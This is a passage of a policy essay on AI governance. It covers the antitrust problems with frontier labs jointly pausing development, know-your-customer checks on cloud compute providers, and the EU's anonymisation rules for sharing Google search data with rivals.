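Google's objections to selling Chrome were mostly about security. It argued that users would be less safe because the browser depends on Google's systems, such as the one that warns people about dangerous websites. It also told officials that a breakup would harm national security by weakening the United States against China in AI. That second argument is almost the reverse of the worry about racing, because on that view a faster American developer is the safer outcome.

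Judge Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because he expected the separation to be messy and risky. OpenAI had said at the remedies hearing that it would be interested in buying Chrome, so a sale might have strengthened an existing frontier developer without creating a new one. The government has not appealed the refusal, so a forced sale of Chrome or of the AI stakes is no longer at issue.

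### The labs' request for antitrust cover

Existing developers could also agree to slow down, however many there are. A pause by one company would only change which company leads. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other frontier developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. But according to Law360, the companies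 have asked for a broad exemption.

The request drew criticism. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The regulations would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let the incumbents cooperate. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

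President Trump objected for a different reason, asking why industry leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. This is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's view that the rules would protect the leading companies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

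Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the justification. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* examines four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers stop work on similar models when one of them fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

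- If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may well find it illegal per se.
- If each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor says so, it has a better case for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still halt another's work.
- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

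A pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other of dangerous results and check that everyone has stopped. But Felstead points out that these same steps help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product. Most markets don't pose that risk, but the engineers could have made a similar argument about people who walk under a badly built bridge.

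### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, who they think are getting less for their money. They have asked for an injunction and treble damages (three times the harm they can prove).

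The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

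The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies themselves endanger AI safety.

The companies have a reasonable defence. Courts generally don't treat competitors' awareness of each other's plans as an agreement, and an executive who praises a proposal hasn't necessarily committed to it. The weeks of joint work are harder to explain this way, though companies can cooperate on safety tests without agreeing to delay anything. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed competition, which is difficult when nobody knows how quickly the models would have improved without it.

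Even a weak case could discourage cooperation. A lawyer who reads the complaint may conclude that it is dangerous for a company to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would protect some of these agreements. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. Companies could share information about these risks and agree to delay developing or releasing a model. Before a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

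If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. The Justice Department could still seek an injunction if their plan was likely to increase such risks overall. These safeguards are substantial, but the bill sets no time limit on a delay and requires notice rather than approval. It also keeps the notices secret, so smaller competitors might not learn that the leading companies had agreed on a delay.

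AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records the bill's introduction in the Senate on 23 July. Senators had tried to use the annual defence bill earlier in the year and had secured a narrow exemption in it, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Representative Bob Latta proposed similar protection in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

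*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could make an exception for restrictions that clearly reduce a safety risk, provided they are public, temporary and open to review. That would be better than the Senate bill's secrecy. Congress could also copy the 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberthreats.

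Felstead also wants the Justice Department and the FTC to replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. A company could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or protect companies from claims under state law, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out, so it would not have stopped the subscribers in *Buist*. The article describes antitrust fears as a central reason why developers don't cooperate more. It cites testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, that these fears had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation by foreign competitors. But the article's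 contributors support the Senate bill and helped to develop it, and companies may find antitrust a convenient excuse for not helping a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption.

Hanley and Rao consider the exemption request a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. Their suspicion is easier to justify for a broad exemption than for Amodei's narrow waiver. Companies that can agree on when to release a model can also protect their current products from competition, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety or that protection was the main aim.

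Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose a statutory exemption, though several would welcome guidance. One notes that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another fears that if courts accept safety as an excuse for weaker competition, companies will cite many other social goals too. A law that required every developer to pause under the same conditions would avoid both problems, but Congress would have to pass it.

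An exemption for American companies would also have limited reach. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open model trails the best public closed model by about three months. If four US companies agreed to stop for six months while everyone else continued, they could lose their lead. The absence of the Chinese developers would matter more to such an agreement than a breakup that turned four parties into five.

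### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how long and how extensively each developer tests a finished model before release, then compare the results before and after a competitor enters the market. They should also record how many competitors there are and how close each is to the leader. If testing shrinks whenever another developer enters, the number of developers matters. If it shrinks only when a developer is about to catch up with the leader, a court could split off a laboratory that is well behind without making the race much more dangerous.

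Google's merger of its two laboratories in 2023 is hard to use as a natural experiment because it came only months after ChatGPT's release, which put pressure on Google for other reasons. Internal documents would be more useful. If *Buist* reaches the stage where the companies must hand over their records, emails about launch dates could show whether managers shortened safety tests because of a rival and, if so, which one.

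The claim that antitrust law prevents cooperation also needs testing. Companies could give an independent researcher a confidential list of the safety projects their lawyers had blocked. If the government then issued guidance or Congress passed an exemption, the researcher could see how many of those projects went ahead. If few did, the main obstacle was probably commercial rivalry.

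## Does wider access to computing power weaken customer checks?

A developer without its own data centre has to rent one, so a cloud provider may know that a company is training a very large model before any regulator does. Safety researchers want governments to use that knowledge. But competition authorities want cloud customers to be able to leave their provider easily, which would make it harder for providers to question them.

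### Why safety proposals rely on cloud providers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and model abilities are not. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, which is hard for the provider to miss. The provider can cut the customer off, and already records hours of use for billing. Supervision is also easier because there are few large providers.

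Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, similar to those banks use to prevent money laundering. The provider would find out who a customer is and who ultimately owns it, since the customer may be a shell company. Full checks would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time so that ordinary customers stayed below it. Above the threshold, the provider would keep records and report high-risk customers. Under some proposals, the provider would also refuse or cut off customers when the government told it to.

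These checks miss developers that own their data centres, as Google does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore describes wider duties, under which developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, and companies would report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. Checks on training also do little about models with open weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument by Alexander that capable open models have made control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete.

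### What the law requires so far

The first detailed US plan for customer checks was *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. It would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

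*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule's identity checks are based on an executive order from January 2021. Its duty to report training runs, which matters most for AI safety, lost its original legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

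A different rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that gap by requiring a licence from anyone who supplies advanced US-controlled chips to an overseas data centre knowing that it will give significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, and they need a licence themselves if they later take on such a customer.

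According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is a kind of know-your-customer (KYC) check, but it covers nationality and ownership, not safety, so it does not restrict a developer in California for being reckless.

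A bill before Congress would go further by giving the Bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled items (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it in January, and a Senate vote was still pending on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the policy institute IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate version too narrow, because it covers customers who rent bare machines but not those who train the same model on a managed service. IAPS cites reports that China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would add about 60% to its advanced computing power.

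A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers choose whether to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that reports a valuable customer may lose that customer to a competitor that does not report, so voluntary reporting is likely to work worst in a competitive market.

State and EU laws with computing thresholds put duties on AI developers, not on their cloud providers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it. A developer could evade detection by not reporting, so a second record at the cloud provider would be useful. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included know-your-customer (KYC) duties for operators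 of large computing clusters, which would have created such a record, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Measures to open the cloud market

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and normally has 30 days to help with the move. Providers may charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. They can still pass on the cost of moving data for a customer who uses several clouds at once.

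In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that transfer fees and technical barriers were locking cloud customers in. It recommended an investigation into whether Amazon and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud services. That November, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act. Designation would bring duties on switching and data portability, but not a general duty to accept every customer.

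Narechania and Sitaraman, among others, would add a duty to treat customers equally. One law can include both this duty and customer checks. An early version of SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers, publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination over access.

### A training run split over four clouds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100. The run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. If the developer divides the work evenly between four cloud providers, each supplies about 17 million chip-hours. The table assumes that the run lasts 90 days and that a chip costs $3 an hour.

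| | One cloud | Each of four clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 17 million |
| Operations | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Chips in use for 90 days | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Customer's bill | $208 million | $52 million |
| Reaches a threshold of 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Reaches a threshold of 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

Any provider would notice a customer who rents 8,000 chips and pays $52 million. It could also see that the chips were constantly exchanging data and working in step, as they do in training. But it couldn't tell from its own records that three other companies were hosting the rest of the run. If the law required providers to report only at 10^26 operations, none of the four would have to report.

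The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. At 10^25, the developer would need at least ten clouds to stay below the threshold at each one, and coordinating a run across them would be slow and awkward. The November export rule uses a much lower threshold, so a Chinese company with 8,000 chips at one overseas data centre would be far above it. The rule also counts the combined capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. It is less clear whether that includes sites with different owners that are connected only by the customer's own software.

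The developer could also use the four clouds in turn. It would rent 32,000 chips from the first for about three weeks, save the partly trained model and continue training at the next. Each provider would see a very large customer leave early, which is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation, such as a better price elsewhere.

Pooled reporting would deal with both versions. Each provider would report each customer's verified owner and chip-hours to a government office, which would add up the hours for each owner. Four reports of 17 million chip-hours would become one total of 69 million, even if the developer had rented through four subsidiaries, provided that the ownership checks were good. The reports should go to the government because providers that exchanged customer lists would learn a lot about their competitors' business.

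A high total wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a frontier model, because a popular chatbot might use as many chip-hours answering customers' questions. The total should therefore lead to an inquiry, not an automatic refusal. Pooling also creates a sensitive database. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned that even the 2024 proposal would create new privacy risks by requiring providers to collect and share information about their customers.

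### Where the two sets of rules collide

Limits on transfer fees should do little harm to these checks, because the fees are a trivial expense for a developer trying to evade the checks. A saved copy of a half-trained model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 15 terabytes. At 9 cents a gigabyte, moving it would cost about $1,350, a tiny amount for a developer spending $208 million. Abolishing the fee would mainly help ordinary companies. One with five petabytes of records would save $450,000 when moving them.

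Switching can still split a customer's history, because the new provider knows nothing about the customer's conduct at the old one. The Bureau noted in its 2024 proposal that malicious hackers quickly move to replacement services after an attack, which makes them harder to track. The Data Act may make the problem worse, since contracts must guarantee that the old provider erases the customer's data after the move. Billing records would probably survive, but detailed usage logs might not. Legislators could fix this by requiring providers to keep a short record of identity, ownership and chip-hours for several years.

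A duty to serve conflicts more directly with customer checks. If a new company with an obscure owner asks for 8,000 chips and won't explain why, a provider that may choose its customers can refuse on a hunch, but a duty to serve would require it to justify the refusal. That would be easy if the law barred everyone from renting that much computing power until their KYC file was complete, because the provider would be treating all customers alike. The November export rule, however, needs an explicit exception. It makes data centres treat customers differently according to where their parent company is based, which a strict non-discrimination duty would forbid.

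The effect of competition on the quality of checks is the hardest to establish, because nobody seems to have measured it among cloud providers. There is good evidence from car inspections, though. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often. Drivers wanted to pass, and the people who breathed the fumes had no say. Cloud customers also choose who checks them, and lax checks could harm other people, but most of these customers have nothing to hide and just dislike paperwork.

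Smaller providers have a particular reason to be lenient with large customers. A customer that spends $52 million accounts for about a quarter of sales at a provider with $200 million in revenue, but a tiny fraction of Amazon's. But the small provider would know that customer very well. Large providers also have conflicts of interest, since they invest in some of the developers they would be checking.

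### The same checks for every provider

If the law requires every provider to carry out the same checks, customers gain nothing by switching providers. But New York's garages all had to meet the same legal standard, and some ignored it, so inspectors would have to audit cloud providers' files and perhaps pose as suspicious customers.

National law also has limited reach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised the Bureau in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* to agree on common requirements with US allies, because the 2024 rule would not bind providers outside the United States. Some companies that commented on an earlier draft expected foreign customers to leave for those providers. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to US-controlled chips, whoever owns the data centre.

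Compliance costs could still favour the largest companies. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) objected to the 2024 proposal on behalf of cloud, hosting and domain-name businesses, most of them small or medium-sized. Their concern is reasonable, because the proposal covered foreign customers of every size. If a web host earns $120 a year from a customer, a $5 identity check takes about 4% of that. Providers could apply for an exemption by showing that they had a good programme against abuse, but a large company with its own lawyers could prepare that application much more easily.

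The objection is much weaker for checks that start at 10^25 operations. Reaching that level takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $21 million. Even a thorough $50,000 investigation would equal about 0.25% of that. A high threshold therefore protects small providers as well as small customers, and the few customers above it are those who matter most for frontier safety. But it would miss hackers who rent a handful of servers, whom the 2024 proposal was originally meant to catch.

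*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a stricter approach, in which only developers that accept oversight could get the newest chips. Developers could not avoid oversight by switching cloud providers. But the officials who decided which developers qualified would also decide who could compete at the frontier, so a rejected company would need a quick way to appeal.

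### Public computing programmes

Governments can also widen access by providing computing power themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the US National AI Research Resource the most developed national plan of this kind. A 2023 task force proposed that it offer computing power and data from several sources through a single portal. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute. The UK has built Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the EU plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

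Public programmes can fit well with customer checks. Researchers usually have to apply for time, say who they are and describe their project, so the operator knows more about them than a commercial cloud provider normally would. The operator can also limit how much computing time each project gets. At the speed assumed above, Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to complete a 10^26 run even if it did nothing else, so nobody could do it unnoticed. A gigafactory could finish in about a month, so it would need the same checks as a commercial provider.

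These programmes won't give a startup enough computing power to challenge OpenAI, but they can support a lot of other work. A university team with 200,000 chip-hours, about 0.3% of what a 10^26-operation training run requires, could train useful small models or test the safety of larger ones.

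## Can search and chatbot records be shared without exposing people?

Sharing search logs can expose people in a way that renting out chips does not, because the logs contain what users typed. In August 2006 the US internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study, after replacing each user's name with a number. According to the trade publication PPC Land, one user's searches covered numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. Journalists at The New York Times identified her as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

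She could be identified because the number linked her searches together; no single search would have been enough. Re-identification, which means linking a nameless record back to the person who produced it, can also use outside data. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, gives the example of Netflix, which published its customers' film ratings without their names. Researchers identified some customers by comparing the dates of their ratings with public reviews on the film site IMDb. The exact time of a search could identify someone in the same way.

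### Crowds and rare searches

A common defence is k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its identifying attributes with at least *k* − 1 others. Suppose a hospital publishes a table of ages, postcodes and illnesses, and *k* is 5. If only two patients aged 43 live in a certain postcode, the hospital has to replace their ages with a range, widen the area or delete the records. An employer who knows a patient's age and postcode is then left with at least five candidates.

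Search text is harder to protect, because the words that identify someone are often the same words that person wants to keep private. To make the text k-anonymous, a search company must delete every query that fewer than *k* people typed in the same words. That removes most queries, since between 80% and 90% of the queries Google receives over 13 months come from a single user each, according to PPC Land's account of the European Commission's decision.

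Google's rivals need these rare queries most. The privacy researcher Desfontaines writes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that any search engine can answer "capital of switzerland". But 15% of the queries Google sees each day are new to it, and people may abandon a search engine that fails on one query in ten. A small company seldom sees an unusual query twice, so it can't learn which pages satisfy the people who type it.

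Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee than k-anonymity. Let *D* and *D′* be two search logs that differ only in one person's searches, and let *M* be a randomised procedure that turns a log into published data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the published data look almost the same whether or not any one person is in the log, however much an attacker already knows. If only one person typed a query, it could not be published without her data, so the first term on the right is zero. With her data included, the chance of publishing it is at most δ, which might be one in a million. If ε is 1, the chance for a query typed by ten people is still at most about 1.3%, and publication can become likely only at around 15 people. The real threshold would be much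 higher, because each person types thousands of queries and the guarantee has to cover all of them together.

Desfontaines, whom the Commission hired to help design its rules, thought such a guarantee was largely incompatible with keeping search data useful. The Commission accepted a weaker guarantee that allows some remaining risk.

### Google's first dataset

Google began licensing European search data on 6 March 2024, the day before its DMA duty took effect. The dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. A second rule withheld or blurred the figures for any search result that fewer than five signed-in users had seen. Together the rules removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries and 30% to 40% of total searches. The two figures differ because a few popular queries account for a large share of searches, so a dataset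 can contain most searches and still omit nearly all the queries that a rival doesn't already know.

The data were about four and a half months old on average when they arrived. A full quarterly file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Only one company bought a licence, and it received a small sample.

Desfontaines believes Google's experts could have done much better if they had wanted to. In May 2026 Google offered an alternative: a language model would replace each rare query with the most similar common one. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording over 13 months.

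### One search under the Commission's rules

The decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to test the parts of a query instead of the whole text. Suppose Anna, who lives in Ghent, Belgium, searches in English on her tablet for "divorce lawyer ghent cost". The results don't help, so she changes the query to "divorce lawyer ghent cost shared house". Google must put both searches through five steps before sharing them.

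1. Google removes Anna's account name, IP address and device identifier, as well as the exact time. It keeps the date, the text, the results she saw and what she clicked. Her other searches that day may also be in the file, but nothing connects them to her.
2. Google splits each query into single words and items such as full names, addresses and phone numbers. It deletes the record unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each of these in the past 13 months. Anna's words are all common, so both searches pass. If she had added her husband's full name, Google would probably have had to delete the record, unless he was well known.
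3. Google deletes any query longer than 95% of distinct queries in the same language. Desfontaines puts the limit for English between 50 and 75 characters. Anna's queries have 25 and 38, but a paragraph pasted from her lawyer's letter would fail.
4. Google replaces Anna's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. It then counts the signed-in users who searched from that region on the same day, in the same language and on the same type of device. If only 700 people around Ghent searched in English on a tablet, Google widens the location to Belgium. If the Belgian group also has fewer than 1,000 people, it deletes the record.
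5. Google links up to three searches in which a user refined the same query. Anna's second query contains the whole of her first, so both get the same random label. If she searches for "chest pain at night" an hour later, that search stays separate.

A rival would therefore learn that someone in Belgium asked what a divorce lawyer in Ghent costs, got poor results and mentioned a shared house. The rare-term rule removes only 10% to 20% of distinct queries. Raising its threshold from 50 users to 100 would increase that share by less than 10 percentage points.

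The European Commission says 95% of users are in groups of at least 29,000, far above the minimum of 1,000, while Desfontaines gives 25,000. Both figures could mislead because they count people who share a region, language and type of device, not people who typed the same query. The text of a query can still be unique, even in a large group.

Wolters Kluwer points out that a query made only of common words can get past privacy filters. Someone might type "baker in wetteren with epilepsy can i drive", which has 43 characters and no rare words. But Wetteren is a small town, and an employee of the rival search engine who grew up there might know exactly who typed it. Separating the baker's searches from one another keeps that employee from linking the others to her, but this query still reveals her epilepsy.

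The rules also protect only the person who types a query. If enough people search for a local official by name, the name stays in the data, and the rival must handle it under the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR. Before applying the rare-term rule, Google found about 2,400 queries containing both a name and an exact address in one week of European data. That is a tiny share of all searches, but a rate of about 125,000 a year. The rule should delete most private addresses, since more than 50 users will rarely search for the same one.

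### What recipients have to accept

The Commission relies on contracts to deal with the remaining risk. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either the two-year record or the large investment required of newcomers. Google can turn away companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a foreign state that poses a serious security or data-protection risk. The data must be at least seven days old when they arrive, and the recipient must delete them after 13 months.

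During those months the data must stay in a separate environment, and the recipient must log every access. An attempt to identify someone breaks the contract even if it fails. Recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose models, but a chatbot company can use it to improve how its product finds web pages. If the company trains a ranking or retrieval model on the data, it must check before launch that the model doesn't repeat any records.

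Keeping Google's data separate from recipients' own data is important because companies such as Microsoft already hold their own logs, and many of their users also use Google. Google argued that recipients would inevitably combine the two, and that neither it nor the Commission could reliably catch them. Google now tells applicants that it must hand over personal data under the rules and "only then rely on the recipients' internal data segregation".

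The regular audits should catch a company that builds a system for matching records, but they are less likely to catch an employee who recognises the baker on a screen and tells a friend. Desfontaines reasonably expects the threat of losing valuable data to keep companies honest, but a nosy employee has less to lose. Applicants can also get a free sample of 1,000 real rows without passing an audit, though that is too few to pose much danger.

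### The two-hour claim

The Commission had to decide how much risk its technical steps could leave for the contracts to handle. It treats the remaining risk as too high if an attacker can do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, retrieve some of that person's searches with high certainty
- choose a random record and, with significant probability, identify its author with high certainty
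- identify a large number of users with high certainty by reasonably simple methods

This list of risks is sensible, but it has no numerical thresholds for "significant" or "high". Two experts could therefore agree on the result of an attack and still disagree about whether the data had failed the test.

In April 2026 Google told Politico that its security team had linked queries in the proposed data to named users in less than two hours. Some of the queries revealed sensitive details such as a pregnancy. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power, and had continued testing for at least two months. The testers also worked without the logging and access controls that would apply to a recipient. In the Commission's view, Google had picked worst cases and had not shown that it could find a chosen person or identify random records.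 Desfontaines adds that Google mostly did not confirm that its identifications were correct.

These replies show that the two-hour figure is a poor measure of the average user's risk. But if Google identified the pregnant woman correctly, the records put her privacy at risk, even though her case was unusual.

The Commission's own tests were also limited. Its two outside experts used a language model to group separate queries that might have come from the same person. They then reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups by hand and found that none directly identified anyone. If the five had been chosen at random, finding none would be consistent with as many as 45% of all the groups directly identifying someone. The result is more reassuring than that because the experts chose the most sensitive groups, but five is still a very small sample.

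A second experiment measured how often an attacker could correctly link queries. Among 1,000 queries, the success rate was as low as 10% for queries on similar topics and close to a random guess for unrelated ones. This is encouraging, because unrelated searches exposed AOL's user. For nearly identical queries in groups of 5,000, the experts reported a 20% success rate. Google noticed that the correct figure was about 50%, and the Commission called the mistake a clerical error. Google also objected that the tests mostly used English queries from a single day, while a recipient can keep 13 months of data in many languages.

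The Commission considerably strengthened the privacy protections in its draft before July. It raised the minimum group from 50 people to 1,000, used larger regions, limited linked searches to three, and removed exact times, screen measurements and advertisers' web addresses. According to PPC Land, the Commission maintained that none of Google's examples breached the three-part standard. Desfontaines gives Google more credit. He says he and the Commission changed the measures whenever Google's experiments suggested the risk was too high. Google's attack was therefore useful, although Google exaggerated what it proved.

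Both sides have interests to declare. Desfontaines has done paid work for the Commission since October 2025. He wrote his article without pay, but the Commission checked it for accuracy and confidential details. Google confirmed that it had paid several of the people who responded to the Commission's public consultation.

An independent test would be more convincing than either side's results. In June Google proposed 60 days of further development with an advisory panel, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA gave it only six months to finish, but the Commission can still reopen the decision if new tests show a problem. Researchers could recruit 300 volunteers willing to reveal their real searches, then ask a separate team to find those people in the anonymised data. If the team found none of them, the true re-identification rate would probably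 be below 1%.

### Google's challenge in the EU courts

Google also argues that the law requires data to be truly anonymous before they leave its servers, so contracts can't make up for weak anonymisation. The Commission relies on draft guidelines that allow contracts to supplement technical measures. It wrote them with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators. Wolters Kluwer thinks the final rules are much better than the draft rules but doubts that the DMA can have a lower standard of anonymity than the GDPR. If the judges agree with Google about the standard, better audits won't make the decision lawful.

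On 29 September 2026 Google sued the Commission in the EU's General Court and asked the court to suspend the order while the case is pending, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled on the suspension by early December. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's complaint that users would neither know about the sharing nor consent to it.

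The court must rule soon for its decision to make a difference. Google's deadline for finalising the dataset was November, and it must set a price by January 2027, so rivals could receive data early that year. A later judgment in Google's favour could stop further deliveries but couldn't undo the disclosure of data that rivals had already read. But rivals have waited since March 2024 for data they can use. EU judges normally require an applicant to show that it would itself suffer serious and irreparable damage. Google's argument is mainly about its users, whose interests judges usually consider later, when they weigh the harm on each side.

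### The American remedy

The US data-sharing order is narrower and less detailed. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered Google to share part of its search index and user data, and to supply rivals with search results and text advertisements. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy* points out that Judge Mehta acknowledged European-style anonymisation could remove the great majority of queries, and apparently accepted that outcome.

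| | EU decision | US judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Search engines and chatbots with a search function that meet set criteria | Qualified Competitors approved by the plaintiffs |
| Anonymisation | The decision fixes the steps and thresholds | The plaintiffs choose the safeguards with the Technical Committee |
| Advertising data | Positions and clicks, without advertisers' web addresses | None |
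| Frequency | Daily batches | Depends on the committee's advice |
| Price | Cost plus a capped return | Marginal cost |
| Duration | Up to five years for each recipient | Six years in total |

The committee has a lot of influence under this arrangement. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* of 29 May 2026 describes the committee's advice on how often data should be shared as among the most consequential parts of its work. The committee can learn from Europe's tests before it recommends a method, but rivals can't yet tell whether the American data will be worth the cost of qualifying.

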